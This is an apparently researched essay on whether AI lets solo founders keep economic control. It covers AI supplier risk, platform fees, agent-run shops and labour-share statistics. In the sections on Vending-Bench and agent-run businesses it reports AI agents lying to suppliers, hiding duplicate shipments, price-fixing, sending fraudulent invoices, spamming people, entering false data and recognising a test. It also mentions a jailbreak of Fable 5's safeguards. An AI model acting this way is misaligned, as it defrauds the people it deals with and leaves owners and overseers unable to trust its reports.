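Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, expects these costs to favour rich companies. GlobalTrading's *Citadel* reports that he predicts a "golden age of entrepreneurial activity" but also says that the price of computing power has risen, and that firms with thin margins may struggle to keep up with those that can absorb the cost. This fits with the thousandfold fall in price, because it applies to abilities that AI already has. Firms that compete on having the best AI, as trading firms do, have to keep buying the newest models, while someone who sells booking software can usually manage with an older one.

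Founders also depend on AI suppliers, which can change their terms quickly. Anthropic, for example, set three different terms for subscribers' use of Fable 5 within six weeks. When the model launched on June 9, subscriptions included it only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. At its relaunch on July 1, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on it for a week before needing credits again. From July 20, the more expensive plans included it, still at half of the limits, while subscribers to cheaper plans continued to need credits. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits the last change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the next version, in September, cut costs for some users. Such changes can help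 or hurt founders, but a solo founder has no say in them.

Suppliers can also become competitors. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists Claude Science, an app that brings together the software researchers use most. A founder who sells a similar product built on Claude now competes with the company that supplies its main component, and Anthropic doesn't have to pay the list price for its own model. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, argues in *Notes on AI Apps in 2026* that the big AI companies have too many priorities to take over every market. Its best evidence is that startups added more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025 from coding, even though coding is a central business for the AI labs. That figure doesn't show how much the startups kept after paying for models, but they probably wouldn't have added so much revenue if suppliers could easily drive them out.

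### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A founder can lose access to a model even when the supplier wants to keep selling it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, though its other models kept working.

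The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Businesses that bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Mythos 5 came back only for selected American organisations, but Anthropic had never offered it to the general public.

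The direct damage to small businesses was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few founders could have built a product that depended on it, and those who had switched could go back to an older model. A similar order against a model that firms had used for a year would have been far more serious, because products that needed it would have gone without it for almost three weeks, long enough for many customers to leave.

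When Fable 5 returned, it also had a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic admitted would block more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a founder whose product relied on Fable 5 for coding could get worse results for some customers without changing anything.

Foreign founders have more reason to worry. Anthropic cut off all customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. With such a check, American citizens could have kept the model, while a founder in Nairobi or a foreign founder in Chicago would have lost it and had to compete against Americans who still had it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

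Even founders with a second AI supplier might have lost access to the newest models in June 2026. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on June 26 that it would temporarily limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request. For a few days, most founders could use neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model.

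Hart and Moore's example of the chef covers a yacht owner who demands a share of the value, but not a harbour authority that orders the yacht to stay in port. No contract between the chef and the owner can prevent such an order.

### Platforms between the founder and the customer

App stores and marketplaces charge for access to customers. Apple takes 30% of in-app purchases, or 15% from smaller developers. The Star cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that Apple collected $34.21 billion of the $114.02 billion spent in 2025. That is exactly 30%, so Appfigures seems to have applied the full rate to every sale, and Apple's real share was probably lower.

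Platforms charge commission on the price rather than the profit, so the commission takes a larger share of profit from businesses with thin margins. The table applies Apple's rates to the booking software without the AI assistant.

| Price per year | Commission | Margin per customer | Customers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | $30.00 | 500 |
| $50 | 15% | $22.50 | 667 |
| $50 | 30% | $15.00 | 1,000 |
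| $23 | None | $3.00 | 5,000 |
| $23 | 15% | −$0.45 | Impossible |

At $23, even the lower rate costs the seller $3.45 per customer, which is more than the margin. Sellers can avoid the fee by showing advertisements instead of charging, but they then depend on an advertising network.

Platforms also decide who can enter their markets and when. Apple's staff review every app before release. In March, one developer complained of waiting about a month without any communication. Apple replied that the app had needed extra technical checks and that the company reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

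A platform's payment rules can affect which sellers lose most from crowding. In Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service for books, readers pay a flat fee, so a new AI-written book competes with every other title for borrowing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of human-written books over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in the service.

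AI assistants may soon determine which products customers see. In *Sidekick AI is killing App Store discovery*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, one app developer blames falling traffic on the e-commerce company's assistant. The developer says it keeps recommending the same two or three apps in each category, so more merchants install them, which raises their ranking and leads to more recommendations. Other developers blame the flood of new apps.

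In the *Toolflation* (2026) experiment, AI agents acting for sellers rewrote the descriptions of competing software tools, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose which tools to use. The experiment covered two markets and used five AI models for the sellers. With the vendors' original descriptions, the most capable tool won 63% of choices in one market and 80% in the other. After the rewriting, its share fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of market and model, often because other sellers exaggerated. In one case, it ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

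A founder with the best product could lose most sales because customers happen to use a particular assistant. Buyers in an ordinary shop can also rely on reviews, returns and their own experience, which should limit this effect.

### What limits suppliers and platforms

Founders are best protected from high AI prices where they can credibly switch suppliers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). An open-weight model would cut the cost of the assistant in the booking software from $10 to about $1 a year per teacher. The option to switch limits what a closed supplier can charge, even if few founders use it. If the closed model's better answers are worth $4 a year per teacher to the seller, the seller gains by switching once the closed model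 costs more than $5.

Downloaded models also protect founders against a repeat of June 2026, because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a founder already has. Few solo founders want to run their own servers, but several companies can host the same open model, so losing one host matters less.

Despite their low price, open models account for less than 30% of use. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi takes this as a sign that buyers care about much more than measured intelligence. Most firms mainly use a single model, although the share using several has grown. The leading models change often, however, which suggests that many firms aren't tied to one and switch when something better appears. App stores and marketplaces are harder to leave because, unlike switching AI models, leaving them may mean losing customers.

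The law could make it easier to leave a platform, for example by requiring platforms to connect with outside products (interoperability). Stout and Fruits (2025), in *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*, oppose such mandates. They think governments should act against companies that exclude competitors instead of dictating how AI products work, and they expect open models to keep the market open to newcomers.

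The history Stout and Fruits recount gives some support to requiring access. A 1956 settlement forced the telephone monopoly AT&T to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty, and many new chip companies followed. In 1968, US regulators made AT&T let customers attach other companies' devices to its network, which opened the market for modems and answering machines. Stout and Fruits warn that compulsory licensing has costs and that the 1956 settlement isn't a general model. But a case against a platform that excludes competitors can take years, and a founder with five months of savings needs access in the meantime.

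Founders may also keep gains from AI if they have something it doesn't copy, such as a licence, a reputation or a place in a local market. In a town with six licensed electricians, newcomers can't enter the trade just by using a chatbot. If AI saves each electrician $5,000 a year on paperwork, they may keep much of that money, although they could pass it on to customers if they compete on price. Experience may offer similar protection online. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a study in which demand rose for skilled freelancers whose work AI complements, such as machine learning programmers, and fell for beginners in the same fields.

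Medvi's founder lacked these assets. Anyone could build a similar website with AI, but Medvi had to rely on outside doctors and pharmacies, whose fees were its largest expense. It kept about 16% of its 2025 sales as profit. That made its owner rich, but a shop with $85,000 in sales and the same margin would earn less than $14,000.

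## What the owner still decides when AI agents run the business

An owner with good margins and a choice of suppliers can still fail the control test if AI agents make the decisions. Control has four parts, and an owner can lose them one at a time. The first is legal ownership, which is the right to collect the business's profits, sell it, close it or replace whoever runs it. The second is setting its goals, such as earning $60,000 a year with free weekends. The third is making daily choices, such as those about prices, refunds and suppliers. The fourth is understanding why the business makes money well enough to guess what a change would do.

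Suppose the owner of the booking software tells an agent to raise profit, then looks only at the monthly total. The agent refuses more refunds and raises the price for teachers who rarely shop around, and profit goes up by a tenth. The owner meant to give up the daily choices, but the total doesn't show where the extra money came from, so the owner gradually stops understanding the business as well. A year later, the agent proposes selling to dance schools. The owner can't judge the idea but agrees because profit has been rising, in effect letting the agent set the goals too. The owner's legal rights haven't changed, and the owner could still sell the company or switch off the agent tomorrow.

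How far owners can drift in this direction depends on how well agents run a business without people.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and secretly played the part of the wholesaler.

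The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

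Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The business then rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London. The most helpful change was a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

A second agent, the shop's "chief executive", helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. Owners who rely on one AI agent to supervise another may therefore get little oversight.

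People still stepped in often. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to handle each purchase.

The system did worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to trick it. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Ordinary customers wouldn't try as hard to trick it, but a shop on the open internet would attract some people who would.

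### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated version of the same business. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, found that models often got worse over long runs even though each step was easy. Running a shop is harder than completing a series of separate tasks because, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

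In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of which overcharge or go bankrupt, and its score is its final bank balance. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average.

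The balance doesn't show how a model earned the money, so an owner who looked only at the balance could miss serious misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier about its last distributor's prices, quoting about 79% of what it had paid. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a version of the benchmark where several models compete, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games, which would be a crime in a real American market. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times, so this behaviour can change a lot between versions of the same model.

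Scores are also hard to interpret when a model recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recalled details of the paper about the test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. That caution might have done less harm in a real shop, where a supplier's bankruptcy is usually genuine.

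### Shops and companies that agents ran in 2026

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, left the rest to Luna, an agent running on Claude models. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling the hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and consults a human "Board" when tools break or the strategy is unclear.

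Luna wrongly told Sherwood News that it owned the shop. Who owns the shop matters to its two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they don't depend on Luna's judgement alone.

In August, news sites reported that Luna had fired one of the shop's workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and acted only after a reminder, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended the dismissal and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter who visited in September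 found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its manager, an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, opened the café in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity, permits and accounts with wholesalers, but by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). Some of that spending was for set-up, and some was for 3,000 rubber gloves, because Mona lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of its working memory. Mona also bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, relayed in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). In November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the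 café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, 2026).

Agents have also misbehaved when running companies that exist only online. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and the researchers voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them unwanted messages. The instruction was partly to blame because it set a goal but no limits. A human manager would normally assume that "as much money as possible" excludes fraud, but an owner can't yet count on an agent to assume this.

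The newest models behaved better in December but still lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
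| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, even though it turned away paying customers by reading a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Fable found real customers, mostly for funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but spent too much on advertisements to reach them. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked bought anything, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 against spending of about $1,710, so Fable would have nearly broken even if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

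These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which may have been larger than the losses. Bottleneck Labs spent about $400 per model on computing in 72 hours. But few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either.

The models also differed in what they left to people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms on a company's behalf and filed 21 requests for human help. Neon handled tasks that the other two sent to a person, but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. An owner would find Neon more convenient but would not know that the company had given false information.

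As of December 2026, leading models can set up a company, find customers and keep it running for days, but none has shown that it can make a profit in a new business without human help. They do better in simple businesses. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that people could hardly improve on the AI vending machine at Anthropic, and that AI might be able to run something like Walmart in two years. Petersson has a commercial interest in this forecast because Andon Labs sells a platform for running autonomous companies.

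### Founders who already delegate

Founders don't need agents that can manage without any help. They need agents that do most of the work and pass on the rest.

In December 2025, Ben Broca founded a company in Sausalito, California, that sells AI tools to other founders. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) reports that the company has 10,000 paying customers and no employees, and expects $10 million in revenue this year. These figures are less certain than Medvi's, which reporters checked against accounts, because the article is a second-hand summary and its publisher used AI to gather the information.

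By this account, AI answers Broca's email, writes and repairs the software, signs up new customers, handles their requests and pays refunds. Broca could not do this by hand. If each customer sent one request a month and each reply took three minutes, the replies alone would take 500 hours a month, about three full-time jobs.

Broca has kept some large decisions. At first the company paid for Claude based on usage and lost money on many customers, so Broca switched to a free Chinese open model. Broca also chose to take $30 million from investors. Such investors usually want a say in major decisions, so a founder with no employees may still have to answer to them.

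Xiaoyin Qu, the founder of HeyBoss.AI, has gone further and sells an AI chief executive. Qu stepped aside in 2025 for an agent named Astra (a different system from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). A newer product, Tycoon.us, offers the same arrangement to others, according to NewsTimes' *When firms go low, employees go solo*. A founder types in a goal, such as increasing traffic tenfold. The AI chief executive writes a plan, assigns the work to other agents, follows their progress, and refers decisions to the founder only when needed.

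| Business | Who owns it | Who makes the daily choices | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Luna | Broken tools, doubts about strategy, a dismissal |
| Broca's company | Broca and investors | AI agents, for most tasks | Choice of AI model, fundraising |
| A company on Tycoon.us | The founder | The AI chief executive and its agents | Whatever the AI chief executive refers |

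With Tycoon.us, a lot depends on who chooses which decisions go to the founder. If the agent does, the founder sees only the problems the agent recognises. Claudius did not recognise the onion contract as a problem. The founder could instead set the rules in advance, for example by requiring approval for any contract longer than a month or any payment above $500.

The owner also has to choose the goal carefully. A goal such as ten times the traffic is easy to measure, but Fable's companies got plenty of clicks and still lost money. Qu says the AI chief executive learns from all the companies it manages without compromising their privacy, which could help a beginner a great deal. But two rival founders might then be getting their strategy from the same AI, and neither could tell whether its advice suits one of them better.

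### Hiring a manager, or approving what you can't judge

Optimists compare delegating to AI agents to hiring a manager. A restaurant owner who hires one gives up some daily decisions, such as the menu, but gains time to open a second restaurant. Few people would say this owner has lost economic agency. Qu similarly argues that AI will handle execution and even leadership better than people, while the founder supplies the vision. An AI agent that does a manager's job for a few hundred dollars gives more control to someone who could never have afforded a manager.

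A human manager who commits fraud can lose a career or go to prison, so the owner can trust the manager without checking everything. An agent that sends false invoices faces no such penalty, and the owner has to deal with the consequences. Agents are easier to supervise in another respect, because their written reasoning is a record that no human manager leaves. By reading it, Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 inventing prices. But the record only helps an owner who reads it, and a year of the simulated vending machine alone produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

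Pessimists expect owners to end up approving things they can't assess, and experiments on how professionals use AI advice give them some support. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. In one problem, the consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI gave the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations higher, so a client would have found the wrong advice more convincing.

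Better AI may make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters given the weaker AI put in more effort and judged more accurately than those given the stronger one.

Both experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier and tested employees, whereas owners lose their own money when they are wrong. But owners also have an incentive to stop checking. In the booking-software example, checking one decision costs the owner $3 of time. If the agent gets one decision in 100 wrong, finding each mistake costs $300 on average. If it improves to one in 1,000, the cost rises to $3,000, and an owner whose typical mistake costs $500 saves money by no longer checking, even without pressure from rivals who don't check.

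An owner can avoid much of this without checking everything. Limits on what agents may do, like the rule that kept Claudius from paying suppliers, work even when nobody is watching. But they don't help the owner understand the business, which probably requires doing some of the work. If the owner of the booking software spent one day a month answering customers personally, that would take 96 hours a year, worth about $2,900. Spread over 2,500 customers, this is $1.15 each per year, a price difference few music teachers would notice.

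So far, agents' mistakes have forced most owners to stay involved. The pessimists' argument will be much harder to answer once agents can go months without an obvious mistake, because owners will then stay involved only if they choose to.

### Companies without a human owner

In every case so far, a person or a company that people own stands behind the agent. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may not require this. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person that can hold property, sign contracts and sue. Its owners, called "members", can arrange its affairs almost as they like in a private contract known as an operating agreement.

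In Bayern's route, someone forms an LLC as its only member. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software determines. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Although the software is not a legal person, it now directs one, so it can in effect own things and make deals.

Bayern's argument is weakest at its last step, which leaves the company without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adapted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, which is not on the Act's list of rules that such agreements may not change. To get around a stricter law, Bayern suggests having two LLCs own each other, so that no human owns either.

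Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, doubts in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would read the law this way. Legislators most plausibly allowed a company to have no members so that it could survive its last owner's death until an heir took over, and a judge could refuse to let that gap become permanent. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern is probably right and finds this alarming, because criminals could use such companies and nobody could jail the software. LoPucki also expects bans to be hard to achieve, since states compete for registration fees.

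No court seems to have settled the question. Delaware, where many startups register, dissolves an LLC that has no members unless someone takes over within 90 days or another period set in its operating agreement, and a founder might try to set that period at 100 years. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, but these may not block Bayern's route, in which the company, not the AI, is the legal person.

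Practical obstacles are more immediate. A company has to name a responsible individual to get a tax number, and banks normally ask who controls it before they open an account. A founder would also have to give up the profits for good, which few people would do on purpose. A founder who wanted to could still pay someone to be named on the forms and take no further part. Software would then make every decision, and nobody would have a right to the company's money.

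## Whether many small businesses give people weight in the whole economy

The last of the four tests, collective weight, depends on how much small owners produce, spend and invest together.

### How much the smallest businesses produce

The Census Bureau's Nonemployer Statistics cover businesses that have no paid employees, are subject to federal income tax, and take in at least $1,000 a year ($1 in construction). In 2022, 29.8 million of these businesses had $1.7 trillion in receipts, equal to about 6.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) (Census Bureau, 2025). In 2023, their number grew by 616,000 to 30.4 million and their receipts rose to nearly $1.8 trillion, but those receipts fell to 6.4% of GDP (Census Bureau, 2026).

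Even 6.4% overstates what these businesses produce, because receipts are everything customers pay, while GDP counts only the value each business adds. If an online seller buys a lamp for $80 and sells it for $100, the receipts are $100 but the seller has added only $20 of value.

According to the Census Bureau (2025), 36.4 million American businesses took in $50.0 trillion in 2023. Businesses with no paid employees made up 84% of the total but accounted for 3.6% of the receipts.

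Profit is a better guide to the value nonemployers add, since they pay no wages. *Sole Proprietorship Returns, Tax Year 2022* (Dungan and Snyder, 2025) counted 31.0 million tax returns from sole proprietors, whose businesses are not legally separate from them. Their profits came to $410.7 billion, about 1.6% of GDP. Sole proprietors are only a rough match for nonemployers, because some sole proprietors have staff and some nonemployers are partnerships or companies. Owners also have a reason to underreport their earnings. Still, nonemployers' true share of output is probably closer to 1.6% than to 6.4%.

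The newest business owners may add even less to people's weight in the economy than the totals suggest. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) reports that taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 nonemployers in 2023, about a fifth of the total increase. Someone who drives for a ride-hailing app counts as a business owner in these statistics, but the app usually sets the fare and chooses which passengers to offer the driver.

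Small employers matter much more. Firms with fewer than 500 employees took in $13.18 trillion in 2017, or 35.6% of all receipts (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2024). Their share had long been falling because larger firms' receipts grew 2.8 times as fast. This group also includes firms with 400 employees, which are very different from the business a laid-off office worker can start with AI.

### A few large earners and many tiny ones

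The average nonemployer took in about $59,000 in 2023, before expenses, but most take in far less. In 2019 Census Bureau figures for groups such as women and ethnic minorities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of nonemployers had receipts under $25,000, and fewer than 1% had receipts over $500,000. Across all owners, the Bureau's 2022 counts by sector add up to 963 nonemployers with receipts over $5 million, about one in 31,000. Of these, 542 were in finance and insurance, and five were in professional, scientific and technical services, which include consultancies and many software firms.

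That last number may be too low. The Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* describes a limit on receipts for each industry, and the Bureau does not count businesses above it as nonemployers. The rule makes sense for a restaurant, which could hardly reach the limit without staff. But a founder who runs a software company with AI agents could exceed it and drop out of the count. The statistics may therefore miss some of the optimists' best examples, but they would have to miss many to change the totals much. A thousand missing businesses with $10 million each in receipts would add only about 0.6% to nonemployers' total.

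Tax returns show that most owners receive little of the profit. In Dungan and Snyder's data, 88.7% of sole proprietors had receipts of $100,000 or less, and together they earned 30.1% of the profits, or about $4,500 each. The other 3.5 million averaged about $82,000. Many of the small businesses are side jobs, and the Census Bureau (2025) notes that a nonemployer business may not be its owner's main source of income. An owner with a low profit is therefore not necessarily poor, but the business has little economic weight.

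### How many businesses would replace a tenth of wages

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Much of that fall came before generative AI, so AI can't be the only cause.

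Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. But the measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so if an accountant leaves a $60,000 job and earns the same from a new business, the share falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed and has still reached a record low, so people moving into self-employment can't be the whole explanation.

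In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation and hours worked rose slightly, so workers haven't become poorer on average. But output per hour rose by 2.4%, and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. This looks like a mild form of the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Suppose AI wiped out a tenth of employees' income, and new solo businesses had to replace it. Nonemployers' receipts of $1.8 trillion were 6.4% of GDP in 2023, so GDP was about $28 trillion. If employees receive about half, a tenth of their income is roughly $1.4 trillion a year. (The economy has grown since 2023, so the current figure is higher.)

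| Owner's profit per year | New businesses needed |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 14 million |
| $60,000 | 23 million |
| $13,300, the average for sole proprietors in 2022 | about 105 million |

At $60,000 per owner, the country would need 23 million new businesses, nearly seven times the number of sole proprietors with receipts above $100,000. About half of new employer businesses last five years. If solo businesses survive at the same rate, about 45 million people would have to start one for 23 million to be open five years later. At the current pace of six million applications a year, that would take more than seven years, even if every applicant opened a business and every surviving business paid its owner $60,000.

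The businesses would also need customers. Sole proprietors in professional services keep about 41% of receipts as profit. At that margin, profits of $1.4 trillion require sales of about $3.4 trillion, nearly twice what all nonemployers take in now. Some of the customers would be people who had just lost their wages. If AI made the economy much larger, there might be enough demand, but the owners of AI would probably receive a good part of the extra income and decide where to spend it.

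A smaller loss would be much easier to make up for. Replacing 1% of employees' income would take about 2.3 million businesses earning $60,000 each, which is still a lot but achievable if AI makes solo businesses more profitable. New businesses could therefore soften a modest fall in wages, but they could not replace wages as most people's main source of income unless they became far more profitable than existing ones.

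### Who owns the chips, data centres and models

Owners influence what the economy will produce partly through what they invest in. For sole proprietors, depreciation (the amount they deduct from income for equipment) gives a rough idea of that investment. Dungan and Snyder put this depreciation at $42.1 billion in 2017. Amazon alone spent about $83 billion on property and equipment in 2024, much of it on data centres. The years and the accounting differ, but that is about twice the total for tens of millions of sole proprietors.

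Chips and cloud infrastructure are similarly concentrated. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a profit of $72.9 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025, nearly 18% of what all 31 million American sole proprietorships earned in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. These figures are at least a year old, and AI companies have grown quickly since.

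Models are the easiest part for a small owner to obtain, because some are open-weight. But having a copy of one gives the owner no say in what the next model can do.

Share ownership is very unequal, although a few large companies with many shareholders could in principle spread wealth widely. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* show that the richest tenth of American households held close to nine-tenths of shares and mutual funds in 2025, while the bottom half held about 1%.

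### Whether many owners have political influence

Small owners might have political influence out of proportion to their output. Thomas Jefferson hoped that the United States would remain a country of small farmers, because people who depend on others for a living are easier to control. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), the political philosopher John Rawls made a more general argument for a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and skills widely so that a small group can't control the economy and, through it, politics. He thought a welfare state was not enough, because it lets a few people own most of the capital and helps the losers only afterwards.

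Rawls's argument supports spreading capital, but not small businesses in particular. A household with shares in an AI company also owns capital, and those shares may be worth more than a booking-software firm that dozens of rivals can copy. Jefferson's argument fits small businesses better, since an owner with no boss can speak freely. But a founder who depends on one app store may be as wary of criticising it as an employee is of criticising an employer.

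Organised small businesses can influence policy. In 2022, the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require Covid vaccination or testing. One of the challengers was the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms. Solo founders have no comparable record yet, and their interests may differ from those of firms that employ people.

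The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups struggle to organise. Suppose a new rule lets three AI suppliers raise their prices, costing each of 23 million solo owners $100 a year. Together the owners lose $2.3 billion a year, and each supplier gains about $770 million. A supplier can sensibly spend millions on lobbying for the rule, while no owner would spend more than $100 to stop it, and most would leave the work to others.

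Evidence on American politics mostly supports this pessimism. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared policy outcomes on 1,779 questions with what different groups wanted. Average citizens' views had almost no separate effect on policy after accounting for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they often agreed with affluent people. The study compares people by income rather than business ownership, so it can't show whether an employee who becomes an owner gains influence, but it gives little reason to expect much influence for owners with average incomes.

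### Shares in AI, public payments and votes

Those who think influence follows the largest pools of capital want people to own part of those pools. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade considered what would happen if automation cut wages while a few people owned the machines. He feared a society of very rich owners and poorly paid servants. His remedies included spreading private property more widely and having the state own part of the country's capital and pay citizens a dividend from it.

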